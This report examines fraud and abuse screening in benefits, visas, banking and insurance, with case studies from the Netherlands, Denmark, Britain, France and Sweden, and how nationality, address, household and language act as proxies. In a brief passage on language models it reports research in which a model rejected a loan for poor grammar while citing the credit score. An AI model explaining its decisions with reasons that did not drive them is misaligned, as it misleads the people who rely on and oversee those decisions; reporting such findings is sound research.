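# Predictive but unjust features in AI fraud and abuse screening

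## How automated fraud screening works

Automated fraud screening uses software to pick out applications, payments or written submissions that may be dishonest, so that someone can check, delay or refuse them. Benefit offices, tax authorities, banks and visa services all use it. The software scores each case using features, which are pieces of information such as the applicant's income or address. Some features help to find abuse but also single out people who share a nationality, a neighbourhood or a first language, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Using such a feature harms innocent people, but refusing it lets some abuse through. This raises the question of whether an operator or a law may refuse a feature because its use is unjust, even though it predicts abuse.

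### One application, from form to decision

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a convenient example because the city documented it and gave journalists the code. It screened welfare applications in a 2023 pilot, after which the city dropped it. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists the input data as home address and housing situation from the population register, and past benefits, assets and income from the city's own files. The model reduced these to 15 features and computed a risk score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, reports that applications scoring above 0.56 were sent for investigation. Crossing the threshold produces a flag, the system's decision to single out a case for a check, a delay or a refusal.

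In Amsterdam, a flag sent an application to human review rather than rejecting it. One enforcement employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from the income department, made the decision. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home, so a flag was a burden whatever the decision.

The city's model learned how much each feature should count from past investigations, rather than from weights set by city staff. Each investigation had a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Here the label was whether a case was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the model learned from a population quite unlike the one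 it scored.

Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* analyzes a Rotterdam model that ranked every welfare recipient in the city using 315 inputs. Officials chose whom to investigate from the top 10%, about 1,000 people a year. A cut-off by rank fixes the number of suspects in advance, even in a year with little fraud.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, as they come in. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a high-risk request goes to an employee who also receives cases from a control group and does not see the score or learn that a model sent the case. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) reports that payment stops during the review and that the outcome goes back into the algorithm. The next version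 of the model then learns partly from cases that the current version selected.

### Payments, documents and models that read

A card payment passes through the same stages much faster, usually without a human looking at it before the decision. According to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), card-fraud systems look for purchases whose place, time or frequency departs from the cardholder's own habits. Benefit systems instead compare a claimant with an administrative norm for the whole population, such as what a household normally looks like. A purchase abroad may be unusual for one cardholder, whereas four unrelated adults in a flat are unusual only compared with other households. But a bank can also score a payment by its country of origin, in which case it too judges by group.

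A written submission, such as a loan application in prose or a letter supporting a claim, includes its writer's name, spelling and dialect along with the evidence. A scoring model with listed features can use these details only if someone adds them as features, and an auditor can read the list. A language model reads the whole file, including these details, and has no list of features for an auditor to check.

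Governments are starting to use this kind of tool. The US tax agency is piloting an AI agent for rote work on cases already flagged as possible fraud, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have paid for AI to analyse food-benefit cases.

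Language models can often infer a person's ethnicity from their name. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested models on names from Florida and North Carolina voter files. The models reached up to 84.7% accuracy on balanced samples, compared with 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines surname and place of residence. A screening model might have this ability and never use it.

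*MortarBench* (2026) used a task closer to the actual work. It planted deposits in bank statements, varied only the payer's name, and asked models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Baseline models picked out deposits with non-English names more often than those with English names, by an average of 58.3 percentage points. A purpose-built mortgage agent still showed a gap of 33.1 points. Because the prompt asked about foreign origin, the models had a reason to look at names, though a weak one.

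A model's stated reasons for a decision may not be what drove it. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same finances in flawless English, but its explanation for the rejection cited the credit score. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for a list of the features it uses. Omitting a person's group from the prompt may not prevent bias either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models showed more bias when a name or writing sample implied the group than when the prompt stated it.

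### Fraud, error and theft

DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) classes an overpayment as fraud if three conditions are met: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on the claim, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without any sign of intent, the same overpayment is classed as claimant error. If the department caused the overpayment, it is official error. In the 2025–26 financial year, fraud made up 2.2% of benefit spending, claimant error 0.6% and official error 0.4%.

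DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that these figures count a case as fraud when intent is suspected but not proven, and that when a claimant fails to supply requested evidence and the claim ends, the statisticians assume fraud unless later evidence removes that suspicion.

Organised identity theft is a different kind of abuse because the named claimant is a victim. Features that describe the claimant therefore do not describe the person committing the fraud. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, puts the theft of US unemployment benefits during the pandemic at between $100 billion and $135 billion, and attributes today's benefit fraud largely to criminal syndicates, which file claims under stolen identities.

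Michigan's MiDAS system shows the harm that conflating these categories can do. Between 2013 and 2015, it accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Among other faults, it spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who truthfully reported a week without work appeared to have lied. According to Gilman, a review of over 22,000 of its fraud findings showed that 93% were wrong.

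MiDAS compared records and looked for discrepancies. It was not a learned model and did not profile anyone. Amnesty International wants states to prohibit risk profiling in social security, but it accepts checks for factual discrepancies about an individual as legitimate, provided operators test them for unequal effects. That position seems right but incomplete, because a discrepancy is reliable only if the arithmetic that produced it is correct.

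The base rate, the share of a group's cases that really are abusive, also depends on what an operator counts as abuse. The following figures all include errors, so the rate of deliberate fraud is lower. About 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid in 2025–26, for any reason. In Rotterdam, about 21% of a random sample of welfare recipients had broken some rule, and the city gave deliberate and accidental breaches the same label. The US food-benefit programme had a payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal 2025, but Blake notes that this includes underpayments and that the errors are largely unintentional.

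### What a flag is worth when abuse is rare

Suppose 100,000 people apply and 1% of the applications are abusive. The system flags 60% of the abusive applications and 3% of the innocent ones. Every application then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is abusive and whether it is flagged.

| | Abusive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 (true positives) | 2,970 (false positives) | 3,570 |
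| Not flagged | 400 (false negatives) | 96,030 (true negatives) | 96,430 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The rates that people quote about such systems are all ratios of these cells, and they answer different questions.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 3.57% |
| Hit rate | abusive flagged cases ÷ all flagged cases | 16.8% |
| False positive rate | innocent flagged cases ÷ all innocent cases | 3% |
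| False positive share | innocent flagged cases ÷ all cases | 2.97% |

An operator can truthfully advertise that its system leaves 97% of honest applicants alone even when five out of six people it flags are honest. In this example, honest applicants outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so the 3% of honest applicants who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the abusive applicants who are caught. With base rate *b*, share of abuse caught *s* and false positive rate *f*, the hit rate (the share of flagged applicants who are abusive) is *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). An operator can also compute these rates separately for each group. If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot equalise the hit rate, the share of abuse caught and the false positive rate all at once.

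In a postcode where the base rate is double, at 2%, it is correct to say that "applicants from this postcode are twice as likely to be abusive", but 98 of every 100 of them are innocent. If the system catches abuse and flags innocent people there at the same rates as elsewhere, its hit rate in the postcode rises to about 29%, so about seven in ten flags are still wrong. If the operator checked everyone in the postcode, it would investigate 49 innocent people for each abusive one, compared with about five under the original system. Postcode is a real but very weak signal here. It can improve a score that already contains better evidence, but it cannot justify suspicion by itself.

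Real systems often do less well than the invented one, whose flagged cases are about 17 times as likely to be abusive as a case drawn at random. DWP reports a factor of around 3 for the advances model, and Rotterdam's internal evaluation found its model only 50% more accurate than random selection. The comparison is a little unfair to Rotterdam, since no system could beat chance by a factor of five with a base rate of 21%. Still, 50% better than chance would mean that roughly a third of flagged cases were abusive, under a definition of abuse that includes honest mistakes.

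Whether a low hit rate is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the tool, reports a median extra delay of one day for flagged requests that staff then approve. A home visit is a much greater burden to impose on five innocent people for each guilty one.

### How a feature becomes a proxy

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, such as ethnicity, sex or disability. A proxy is a feature that carries information about membership of such a group without naming it. Postcode is the standard example, because people of similar origin and income tend to live near one another. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of all applicants but 60% of those in one postcode. If a rule adds points for that postcode, 60% of the people who receive them belong to the minority, three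 times its share of all applicants. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the model adds points for the postcode when it correlates with the label.

How strongly a variable acts as a proxy can depend on who is being screened. Around 20 of Rotterdam's inputs measured some aspect of language, including skill in Dutch. In the general population, poor Dutch is an uncertain sign of ethnicity, because many American professionals in the Netherlands speak no Dutch. But these professionals rarely claim welfare. Lighthouse Reports found that, nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background and 9% have a Western one, so poor Dutch is a much stronger sign of non-Western origin among welfare recipients. Rotterdam eventually acknowledged that its language variables were an unacceptable proxy, but noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy.

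Household type is a harder case because it directly affects entitlement. According to DWP, failing to declare a live-in partner is one of the three main causes of Universal Credit fraud by value, so a benefit office has reason to look at who lives with whom. But household type can also be a proxy for sex. Most single parents are women, so a system that treats single parenthood as a warning sign will send investigators mainly to women.

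Even when a protected trait is removed from the list, other features can act as proxies for it. Amsterdam's 15 features included no explicit reference to gender or racial background, but its designers knew that some might still act as proxies. Amnesty International adds that features that each correlate only weakly with ethnicity may correlate strongly with it in combination. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which brought down a government in 2021, the tax authority used dual nationality itself as a risk signal, but a system with enough other features can have a similar effect without using nationality directly.

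### An opponent who adapts

Fraud screening resembles credit scoring, which also predicts a bad outcome from features. Most borrowers who later default did not plan to, and a borrower can usually improve their score by paying bills on time, which is what the lender wants. A fraudster instead studies the screen and fakes the features needed to pass it. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, quotes an official at the US Social Security watchdog who sees both government and criminals turning to AI for opposite purposes. Better data does not remove this problem. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares a tool for financial fraud with one for public benefits, rates the financial data as high quality but still finds that new schemes and coordinated fraud leave signals the model cannot observe.

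When fraudsters adapt, models can flag innocent people. Fraudsters misstate their circumstances, so, as DWP observes, a fraudulent request may share characteristics with legitimate requests from a specific group. A model then learns the fraud rate among claims that appear to come from that group. Real members may be no more dishonest than anyone else, but the model flags them because fraudsters imitate them.

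Operators therefore want secrecy. In its public record for the advances model, DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often it runs, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

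In 2020 a Dutch court held that the legislation behind SyRI, a closed system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to privacy. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) read the ruling as limited to the circumstances of that case, but they also see it as confirming that transparency matters when a system uses personal data.

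The argument for secrecy is also stronger for some details than for others. If an operator publishes the exact threshold or the pattern of transactions that triggers a flag, a fraudster can stay just below the threshold or avoid the pattern. Disclosing only that nationality or postcode counts helps fraudsters less, though a thief with many stolen identities could use the information to choose which one to present. An honest applicant cannot change nationality to get past the screen, and without disclosure cannot know that it counted.

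## Nationality, address and household type in benefit and visa screening

Agencies rarely disclose voluntarily which features their screening systems use. In most of the well-documented cases, journalists, campaigners or litigants had to obtain source code, redacted manuals or internal studies. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from critics, especially Amnesty International, which is a party to the lawsuit over the French system. Its documents and interviews are valuable, but its legal conclusions represent one side of a dispute, and the agencies have published too little for an outsider to settle it.

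### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the exact amount later. During the 2010s, the government feared widespread fraud in this benefit and made enforcement harsher and more automated. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority introduced a risk model in 2013 that considered whether a claimant was Dutch. Non-Dutch claimants got higher risk scores and so were more likely to be investigated. The authority also held data on second nationalities, but the model used only the division between Dutch and non-Dutch.

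Nationality can reasonably be expected to help predict ineligibility, because foreign parents need lawful residence to qualify and citizens do not. But an official can check whether a particular claimant has lawful residence by looking up their permit, while using nationality only raises suspicion about all foreign claimants. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year.

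The model also adjusted itself as results came in, which led it to concentrate on lower-income households. Amnesty International found that this particularly affected single parents in those households. Removing the nationality input would not have corrected this problem.

Most of the harm came from what the tax authority did after parents were flagged. It treated a missing document or a small unpaid contribution as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit, and it kept to this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Parents who had made a minor error, or none, owed tens of thousands of euros. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. That number doesn't show how many people the model flagged, because officials also picked out parents in other ways, such as by investigating everyone who used a childcare agency under suspicion.

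The affair is still changing Dutch law. In a letter to parliament dated 27 March 2026, the interior minister announced a bill that would let the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights judge complaints about government action in general (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The institute can already judge complaints of race discrimination in benefits and student finance, and it received many after the childcare affair. But someone with the same complaint about tax collection has to go to court.

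The minister argues that administrative courts look mainly at the decision, whereas the institute can examine the steps that led to it. A screening flag is one of those steps. A parent could appeal against a repayment order, and even win, without anyone asking why an official had opened the file. The institute's opinions are free but do not bind the government, so the bill would make discriminatory selection easier to expose without guaranteeing a remedy.

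### Foreign ties in Denmark

Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays Danish pensions and child benefits, worries that recipients will move abroad without reporting it and keep drawing benefits. Agreements within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) make such moves fairly easy to check, but the agency may have no agreement with countries outside the area. It therefore uses a model called Model Abroad, which Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reconstructs from redacted documents and interviews with officials.

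The model estimates the strength of a recipient's ties to each foreign country. Its known inputs include citizenship, entries and exits, property, bank accounts and income, but the agency blacked out others. The model grades ties as "medium" or "high" by comparison with other recipients, so a grade doesn't correspond to a fixed strength of ties. Officials then focus on people with medium or high ties to a country outside the EEA and, among them, on those with the most unusual living conditions.

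An official justified the use of citizenship by saying that foreign pensioners have family to go home to, and so "a larger incentive" to leave. The official also said that Danes moved abroad at "a little bit lower rate". The agency had tested the measure on past investigations and concluded that it made sense to look for cases among people with strong ties outside the EEA. Amnesty International maintains that these inputs do not evidently correlate with fraud. The agency's test suggests that they do, but only among people the agency had already chosen to investigate.

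The agency replied that citizenship counts for little in the model. It said that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad, that citizenship alone never produces more than a weak tie, and that it follows up a case only if the recipient has weak or no ties to Denmark and at least medium ties to another country. If that is right, the model is unlikely to trigger an investigation of a foreign citizen who plainly lives in Denmark. But the agency could then probably drop citizenship without losing much accuracy, and it could measure the loss by running the model with and without it.

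Amnesty International would prefer the agency to rely on simpler indicators such as tax residence. That seems optimistic, since someone who hides a move from the benefit office may well hide it from the tax office too. Border crossings and a home abroad are more relevant than citizenship to where a person lives, although Amnesty is right that neither is proof.

A flag puts the recipient on a list of cases that raise questions, and a caseworker has to review the case before the agency acts on the benefit. In Copenhagen, the municipality sends a letter saying that it has opened a "residence case" after a "register coordination". One of its officials told the researchers that recipients often phone to ask what this means. The letter invites them to send a lease, proof of rent payments or bank statements, and does not mention an algorithm. In *How We Did It*, an article for GIJN, a network of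 investigative journalists, Amnesty's researchers quote a person who compared being under investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun".

Nobody outside the agency knows how often the model flags foreigners who have done nothing wrong, and the agency may not know either. It told Amnesty International that it holds no demographic data on the people its models classify, and that it continually overwrites the record of high-risk cases. Yet its officials said in an interview that they try to catch roughly the same share of real cases in each demographic group. It is hard to see how they could check this without the data. The agency denies that its models have discrimination built into them. Amnesty International still described the agency's profiling as current practice in 2026.

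### Nationality in visa decisions

Visa policy depends on nationality even before screening starts, because the rules determine which nationals need a visa. The British Home Office also used nationality to decide how closely to scrutinise applicants. From 2015 its streaming tool rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly on the basis of nationality, and used a secret list of nationalities that the department considered riskier. Officials spent more time on red applications and approached them more sceptically, while green ones passed quickly.

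The department based the list on its past experience with each nationality, including refusals and breaches of visa conditions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity that took the Home Office to court with the legal campaign group Foxglove, objected that this was circular. An office that scrutinises one nationality more closely will refuse more applicants of that nationality, and those refusals will then appear to justify the scrutiny.

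In August 2020, before the court had heard the case, the Home Office withdrew the tool and promised a redesign, but did not accept the allegations. The charity's challenge ended the tool's use without a judgment, so the case is weak authority for arguing that a similar tool is lawful or unlawful.

The Netherlands still profiles visa applicants. According to Amnesty International, its foreign ministry scores applications for short-stay Schengen visas by the risk that the applicant will overstay, and in practice this distinguishes people by race. The profiling also harms Dutch citizens whose relatives abroad have trouble coming to a wedding or a funeral, and a count of wrongly flagged applications would not include that harm.

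### Address and type of education in Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from home can get a larger grant than those who live with their parents. A student can therefore get the larger grant by registering at another address while still living at home. The Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, looked for such students using fixed rules instead of a learned model. The rules gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those whose registered address was close to their parents' home.

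The distance rule has some logic. A student who rents a room two streets from home gains little from moving except independence and the larger grant, so it is reasonable to wonder whether the student really moved. It is harder to see why vocational students would be more dishonest than university students. Students with a migration background more often attend vocational education and live near their parents, and the checks fell mostly on them, although neither feature is explicitly based on ethnicity.

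A high score could lead inspectors to visit the student's registered address. If they decided that the student did not live there, DUO withdrew the extra grant, demanded repayment and imposed a fine. A student who was out, or who kept few belongings in the room, had to persuade the agency afterwards that they lived there.

A group of journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. The education minister apologised in March 2024, after an external investigation confirmed indirect discrimination. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 current and former students, about €6,000 each. It did not ask each of them to prove that they had lived at the address. An agency that selects people in a discriminatory way may therefore have to give up its correct findings as well as its mistaken ones.

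Amnesty International describes some of DUO's criteria as based on race, but it seems more accurate to call them proxies. This distinction affects how an agency can repair such a system. It can delete an ethnicity field, but if it deletes a proxy such as type of education, distance from the parents' home will still carry some of the same information. Distance also has a stronger claim to be relevant than type of education does.

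### Household type and income in Denmark, France and Sweden

Denmark pays a supplement to single pensioners and single parents, so a couple can gain by claiming to live apart. A second Danish model, Really Single, is meant to find such couples by flagging recipients whose circumstances differ most from everyone else's. Its inputs include the size of the home, past partners and income. The agency uses income partly to find people who report too little to live on alone, assuming that someone else must be supporting them, but this will also pick out people who are just very poor.

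One official gave the example of "20 grown-up people registered in a flat with only two rooms", which most people would find odd, but milder cases are more difficult. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study of older people in Denmark, which found that 3% of the Danish majority shared a home with children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of those with an Arab background, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. A model that flags unusual households is likely to flag these minorities more often, even without data on origin.

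The rule the model helps to enforce is vague. The agency concedes in its guidelines that there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting, and that two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. An official at an organisation for older people described pensioners who had to explain whether they ate with a friend every day and did chores for each other. People would still find it hard to prove that they are single even if the model were better.

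Really Single has a known hit rate, which is unusual among these systems. In 2023, 54% of the cases that the control unit opened were legitimate, so the other 46% presumably involved fraud or error. That compares well with most fraud screening and counts in the agency's favour. But the figure does not separate fraud from honest mistakes, and it is not broken down by group, so the model could be right in nearly half of all cases but much less often in those involving extended families.

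Since 2010, France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has scored everyone who receives family or housing benefits, and 32 million people live in households that receive a payment from it. Each recipient gets a score between 0 and 1, and an investigator reviews those with high scores. According to Amnesty International, the score is higher for people who have a low income, are unemployed, live in a deprived neighbourhood, pay high rent relative to their income, or work while having a disability.

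The fund uses the score to find overpayments, which helps explain these features. Someone whose hours and wages change every month has more to report than someone on a steady salary, and more chances to get it wrong. Combining wages with a disability benefit probably creates similar complications. The features may therefore predict overpayment quite well while showing little about honesty. If so, the fund could also respond by making income easier to report, which would help the people it now investigates.

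The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the code in 2023. In October 2024 it and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system, and ten more joined in 2025. The claimants also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025, which they included in a new brief that December. According to Amnesty International, the study recognised that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. In January 2026 the fund published the source code of its current model, which the claimants welcomed but called insufficient. Amnesty's 2026 account of the case mentions no judgment.

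The Swedish case ended sooner. The Social Insurance Agency had used a machine-learning model since at least 2013 to score benefit applicants for fraud. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that it disproportionately flagged women, people born abroad or with parents born abroad, low earners and people without a degree. Amnesty International reports that after they published, the Swedish data protection authority opened an inquiry and the agency shut the system down. The journalists' findings show who was disproportionately flagged, but not which feature caused the disparity. An agency that wanted to keep such a model would have to identify that feature before it could correct the disparity.

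### Named traits, proxies and the treatment after a flag

The table describes the six main systems. The last column gives each one's latest recorded status, which for the French and Danish systems dates from the first half of 2026.

| System | Feature at issue | How the trait entered | What a flag led to | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Dutch or non-Dutch nationality | Named | Investigation, often repayment of a full year's benefit | Regulator found it unlawful in 2020; compensation for victims of the affair |
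| Denmark's Model Abroad | Citizenship and other foreign ties | Named, with a low weight by the agency's account | Caseworker review, demand for proof of residence | In use |
| UK visa streaming | Nationality | Named | Slower and more sceptical scrutiny | Withdrawn in 2020 without a judgment |
| DUO student grants | Type of education, distance from parents, age | Migration background by proxy; age named | Home visit, repayment, fine | Apology; €61 million in compensation |
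| France's CNAF score | Income, neighbourhood, rent, work with a disability | Mostly by proxy; disability close to named | Investigation | Before the Conseil d'État |
| Sweden's benefit model | Unclear | Sex and foreign origin visible in the results | Investigation | Shut down |

Traits used explicitly as inputs, such as nationality, were the easiest to challenge. Critics could object to nationality without any statistics once they knew the inputs of the Dutch childcare model or the British visa tool. DUO's rules seemed harmless as written, and the harm became clear only with evidence about which students the inspectors visited. In Denmark, the agency holds no data on origin, so critics can object to the citizenship input but cannot measure how the household features affect people of different origins. A ban on only explicit traits would have applied to the childcare model but would not have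 prevented the effect of DUO's checks on students with a migration background.

The harm people suffered depended much more on what happened after they were flagged than on which inputs the model used. In Copenhagen, a flagged recipient has to find a lease and some bank statements. In Britain, a flag on a Universal Credit advance typically delays an honest claimant by a day. The Dutch tax authority took back a year's payments from families who had already spent the money on childcare. Without the nationality input, these demands would have reached different parents, and perhaps fewer of them, but each demand would have been just as ruinous.

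Australia's Robodebt scheme, like Michigan's MiDAS, did this kind of damage without profiling anyone by origin or household. Amnesty International cites a 2023 royal commission finding that the scheme wrongly accused about 400,000 people, and at least two deaths by suicide followed.

The choice of feature still determines which innocent people an agency harms, and it matters more when the procedure that follows a flag is harsher. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of all citizens who apply and 3% of all foreigners. If a wrongful flag costs the applicant €50 in time and paperwork, foreign applicants lose an average of €1 more than citizens. If it instead leads to a wrongful debt of €10,000, the difference is €200 at the same error rates.

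## Location in payments and language in written submissions

Banks, insurers, universities and journals face the same difficulty as benefit offices when they screen for abuse. The country a payment comes from can be evidence of fraud, and the wording of an essay can be evidence of cheating, but both also depend on where a person comes from. Companies disclose even less about their systems than government agencies do, so outsiders learn about them mostly from complaints, surveys and laboratory tests.

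### What a payment reveals about the payer

When someone pays online, the seller and the bank can see the IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection and shows its rough location. They can compare that location with the card's billing country. If someone uses a card registered in Lyon from a connection on another continent, the mismatch is useful evidence that a thief may have the card number. But a student abroad, or a migrant who has kept an account at home, routinely produces the same mismatch. A careful thief can also avoid the mismatch by renting a connection in Lyon.

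When a cardholder moves to another country, a system that learns their own habits will treat payments from there as normal after a while, but one that scores payments by country will keep flagging them as suspicious.

Banks also monitor accounts for signs that the customer is laundering money. They look at cash because criminals often earn it and its origin is hard to trace. In *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the scientist Cor Veenman uses cash as an example of a feature that only looks neutral, since people in some cultures pay in cash more often. ING (2025), one of the largest Dutch banks, admitted in a letter to customers that it had overlooked customs such as using cash during religious holidays. A bank can fix this while still monitoring cash by checking whether a deposit is unusual for that kind of customer, such as someone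 who runs a market stall or a congregation that collects donations at a festival.

Transfers abroad are relevant to screening for money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions violations. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, keeps "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls, which it last updated in autumn 2026. A listing reflects a country's controls and is poor evidence of whether someone who sends money to a parent there is honest.

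Charities run into the same problem. In a survey of 498 Dutch civil-society organisations, nearly a third had had problems with their bank in the past three years, and most of those were active internationally (Driel, 2026, *Onderzoek bankrelaties 2026*). Organisations with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share may be lower.

### A brother's name in a payment description

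In July 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights upheld two complaints against ING. Its press release, *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024), describes both cases. One customer had moved €100 from another bank to his own ING account and put his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. It did the same when he made another transfer, and it would not explain why. The other customer had mentioned her husband in the descriptions of several payments. Each time, ING blocked the payment and asked for his details.

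ING was checking for people on European sanctions lists, whom Dutch banks may not serve. Its software searched payments for parts of the listed names, allowing for typing errors, and an employee then decided whether to block the payment and question the customer. The software did not use ethnicity, but most names on the lists are not Dutch, so people whose relatives have foreign names were stopped far more often. In NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening*, the customers' lawyer, Jelle Klaas, compared the method to searching for Willem Holleeder, a notorious Dutch criminal, by asking about every payment that mentions a Willem.

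ING replied that it had no less burdensome method. It argued that regulators would punish it severely for failing to stop even one payment to a sanctioned person, and that it handled too many payments to investigate each match before contacting the customer. The institute accepted that preventing payments to sanctioned people was a legitimate aim and that screening helped to achieve it. But it concluded that ING had given too little weight to the customers whose payments it wrongly stopped, and had made matters worse by refusing to explain. It therefore found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

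ING could not produce figures on how many payments it had been right to stop. In *Sanctiecontroles*, Van Praag (2024), a law professor and practising lawyer, finds it strange that the institute nevertheless accepted that the method works. The criticism is fair, because without a hit rate nobody can weigh the payments ING rightly stopped against the burden on everyone else.

He puts most of the blame on the Dutch state, because finance ministry guidance allows banks almost no remaining risk. He argues that European law is more lenient. The EU's Ukraine sanctions do not hold a bank liable if it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach, and the EU's rules on instant payments let banks screen their own customers daily instead of checking every payee. He also doubts that searching payment descriptions helps much, since someone evading sanctions is unlikely to write the sanctioned person's name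 there.

ING had reason to fear its regulators, having paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a criminal case over weak checks on its customers. Prosecutors said that one customer, a women's underwear trader, had laundered about €150 million through ING accounts (DutchNews.nl, 2018). The warning sign was that the trader's turnover made no sense for a lingerie business, and a search for foreign names would not have detected it.

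In 2025 the head of ING in the Netherlands apologised to customers and wrote that the problem often lay in how the bank carried out its legal duties rather than in the duties themselves. The second complaint supports this account, which is quite different from the defence ING had offered the institute. ING's policy was to ask about the same person only once. If it had kept the husband's details on record, it could have checked every payment without repeatedly asking the woman about him.

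The institute's rulings do not bind ING, and in 2023 the institute reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Discrimination against Muslims caused by algorithm use by banks*, the organisation that supported the complainants believes the reasoning applies to every Dutch financial institution with similar screening. In August 2024 the institute also ruled against de Volksbank because the bank could not explain why a payment to the Palestinian territories had failed.

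Sometimes the law refers to nationality. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, ING told Russian and Belarusian customers to show a valid residence permit or be blocked from receiving more money. One customer, who had lived and worked in the Netherlands for years, told reporters she found the letter very troubling (NL Times, *ING accused of discrimination for verification checks on Russian, Belarusian clients*, 2022). EU sanctions restricted large deposits by Russian nationals but exempted those with an EU residence permit, so ING had to find out who had one. Nationality here determined whether a legal restriction applied, whereas in the name searches a foreign name only raised suspicion.

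### How many bank customers this affects

The Dutch finance ministry commissions a yearly survey of people who have dealt with a bank or payment company in the previous two years. Hollander and van Werkhooven found in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen* (2025) that 4.9% of them felt discriminated against, down from 6.5% in 2024. The rate was 9% among people with a non-European migration background and 4% among those with none. According to Drimble's *Klanten ervaren minder discriminatie bij banken* (2026), the overall rate fell to 4.1% in 2026.

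The survey measures what people felt, and it covers much more than fraud and money-laundering checks. Of those who felt or suspected discrimination in 2025, only 13% said it arose when a bank asked about a payment, compared with 20% for mortgages. More of them mentioned age than migration background. The overall figure could therefore fall even if payment monitoring did not improve.

Respondents' accounts are more informative about what a check feels like. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that one respondent had to tell the bank how long he had lived in the Netherlands and in which neighbourhood. Another said that his bank had questioned his Russian wife about her "relationship" with a supermarket. Only about 15% of those who felt discriminated against in 2025 had complained to the institution, so a bank that counts complaints will greatly underestimate the problem.

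DNB (2025), the Dutch central bank, concluded that banks had made progress but still had work to do, particularly on indirect discrimination. The markets regulator, AFM, examined five banks for *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), and all five now acknowledge the problem. Much of the report concerns clearer letters, staff training and better complaint handling, which make a check easier to bear but do not change who gets checked. In October 2026 the finance minister told parliament that banks were actively tackling discrimination but still needed to do more to put their plans into practice (1848.nl's *Voortgang aanpak ervaren discriminatie banken* (2026)).

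### Extra checks on insurance claims

Insurers use similar software to separate claims they can pay quickly from claims that may be fraudulent. In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm. She alleged that its fraud prediction program was biased and put Black homeowners through more hurdles than white ones. A second homeowner joined the case in March 2023.

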